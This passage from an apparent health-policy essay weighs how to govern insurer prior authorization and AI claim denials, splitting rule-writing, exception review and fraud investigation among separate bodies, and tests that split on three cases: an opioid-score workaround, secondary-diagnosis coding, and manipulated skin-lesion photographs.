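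The American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, wants independent third parties to authorise treatment. In a 2026 brief, summarised by Common Dreams, it also proposes banning AI denials and requiring a physician to examine the patient in person before refusing care. One of the brief's authors says medical decisions belong with patients and their doctors. That view is in some tension with having a third party authorise treatment, but a third party with nothing to gain from a refusal would at least remove the insurer's conflict of interest.

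The number of reviewers the proposal needs depends on how many decisions go to the third party. If each of Medicare Advantage's nearly 50 million requests in 2023 had taken a reviewer 20 minutes and reviewers worked 1,800 hours a year, deciding all of them would have required about 9,300 full-time reviewers. Deciding only the 3.2 million that insurers refused would have required about 590, and hearing only the appeals about 70. The think tank wants to abolish prior authorization in its present form, so its third parties might see far fewer requests. If they don't, reviewing only refusals seems much more practical than reviewing everything, and it would still include the patients who never appeal.

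Some reformers would rather change payment incentives so that it matters less where the line is drawn. According to TechTarget, the executives who met at the Peterson Health Technology Institute agreed that payment policy was the strongest way to reduce administrative costs. Their suggestions included making providers disclose their coding tools, setting targets for cost growth, and letting a provider skip prior authorization in return for a lower price. The Center for Health & Democracy's fund would bar AI from decisions that alter care, but it also argues that regulating algorithms isn't enough while denying care remains profitable.

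The discount is flawed because it appeals more to clinics that order many unnecessary scans than to careful ones. For example, a clinic charges $1,000 for a scan that costs it $600, and each authorization request takes $25 of staff time. If the insurer refuses 5% of the clinic's requests, the process costs the clinic $25 plus 5% of its $400 profit, or $45 per request, so it would accept a discount of up to 4.5% to avoid this. A clinic that orders many unnecessary scans and has 30% of its requests refused loses $145 per request, so it would accept up to 14.5%. The insurer would therefore have to limit the offer to clinics whose requests had held up in random audits.

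Payment reform can reduce the problem but not remove it. A hospital on a fixed budget, for example, gains nothing from an extra anaemia code, but it does gain from treating fewer or healthier patients. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as an honest record.

### Dividing the work among three bodies

No candidate does well on all six criteria, which is an argument for splitting the job. One body could write the rule, a second could hear exceptions and a third could investigate abuse. Medicare Advantage already divides the work roughly this way. CMS writes the coverage rules, an independent reviewer hears appeals that the plan has rejected, and the inspector general and Justice Department investigate. But few patients reach the independent reviewer, and investigations may come years later.

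Keeping requests for exceptions separate from investigations matters most, because a physician won't explain openly why she wants to depart from a score if her explanation goes straight to a prosecutor. The body that hears these requests should therefore refer one to investigators only when it finds a false statement of fact. A physician who is honest but wrong would be denied the exception but face no other consequence.

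The case for separating exceptions from rule-writing is less clear. A body that decides exceptions to its own rule learns quickly where the rule fails, as the national liver board could when it both published guidance and reviewed requests. But it also has a reason to defend the rule. As a compromise, a second body could decide exceptions and report every quarter which rules produce the most successful requests, and the rule-writer would have to change those rules or explain publicly why not. These counts could mislead if the second body approves requests too readily. The heart boards approve almost every request, which could mean that hospitals ask only when an exception is justified or that the boards are too lenient. Another panel could review a random sample of the same requests to help tell which.

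In the United States, CMS could write the rule for Medicare, and state insurance departments could write it for the insurers they license. Outside review organisations could decide requests for exceptions. They already settle disputes over medical necessity for most private plans, including employer-funded plans that state insurance law can't regulate, and their decisions bind the plan. But a standard review can take 45 days, so they would need a much faster process. Inspectors general and state fraud units could investigate.

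The main drawback of the split is that a case can go unhandled. Each body may think that another is responsible, or they may disagree about where a rule stops applying, as the lung transplant community and HRSA did. FDA would also remain responsible for device security, which makes it a fourth body in any case that involves a device.

### Three cases

The table shows the main failure of the three-way split and of two simpler arrangements.

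| Case | Three bodies | Insurer decides, subject to appeal | Treating clinicians decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid phrase | The covert phrase is still quicker than an exception | The patient runs out of medication during the appeal | Nobody stops a doctor who sells prescriptions until later |
| True but untreated secondary diagnosis | Nobody asks for an exception, and investigators find no falsehood | The insurer can strip out valid codes to save money | The hospital keeps the extra payment |
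| Manipulated diagnostic image | A flattering but authentic picture breaks no rule | The insurer may accept the model's errors when they save money | A clinician can't see the alteration |

Under the three-body arrangement, the physician in the opioid scenario would send her reasons to an independent clinician, who would answer within a day, and the patient could have a few days' supply in the meantime. But typing "lumbago" takes two seconds, so the exception would replace that workaround only if the rule-writer also made the insurer retrain its model to ignore the difference in wording. An insurer deciding alone could fix the model just as quickly, but it would have less reason to ask whether patients who needed the drug were also being refused because of the score. If physicians decided, the honest one would not need the workaround, but insurers adopted these scores after the profession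 had failed to prevent widespread overprescribing.

The second and third bodies have little to do with the anaemia codes, because no patient is waiting for a decision and, if each code is true and the coding rules allow it, there is nothing to investigate. The response falls almost entirely to the rule-writer, who can require treatment before a secondary diagnosis counts, or recalculate the price of the payment group now that it includes milder cases. CMS can do either for Medicare. For private insurance, hospitals and insurers negotiate the price, and a public body would need new powers to intervene. An insurer acting alone can respond sooner by lowering the codes, but it saves money on every valid code it removes. Leaving the decision to clinicians would mostly leave it to the hospitals that employ them.

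Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if its model rates a photograph malignant, and a clinic adds imperceptible noise to the photograph to get that rating. If the model is a medical device, FDA can expect its manufacturer to test for such attacks, but it is unclear whether a model that an insurer builds for its own payment decisions would be a device. An independent dermatologist could look at the original photograph, and an investigator could show that the clinic had altered the copy. Neither could do much about a clinic that photographed the mole from its worst angle. An insurer deciding alone could pay its own dermatologist to check the photographs, but it would be slower to correct a model that missed real melanomas, because it saves the price of a removal each time the model misses one.

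Diagnoses of moles can be checked in a way that billing codes can't, because a pathologist normally examines the tissue after removal. If many of the moles that the model rated malignant for one clinic turn out to be harmless, while other clinics have few such cases, the clinic is probably manipulating its pictures. If the moles turn out to be melanomas, the clinic may have been correcting a bad model. The investigator could therefore tell the two cases apart without knowing whether the clinic added noise to the pictures or chose the angle. The check requires enough removals from each clinic to rule out chance, and a pathologist who doesn't work for the clinic.
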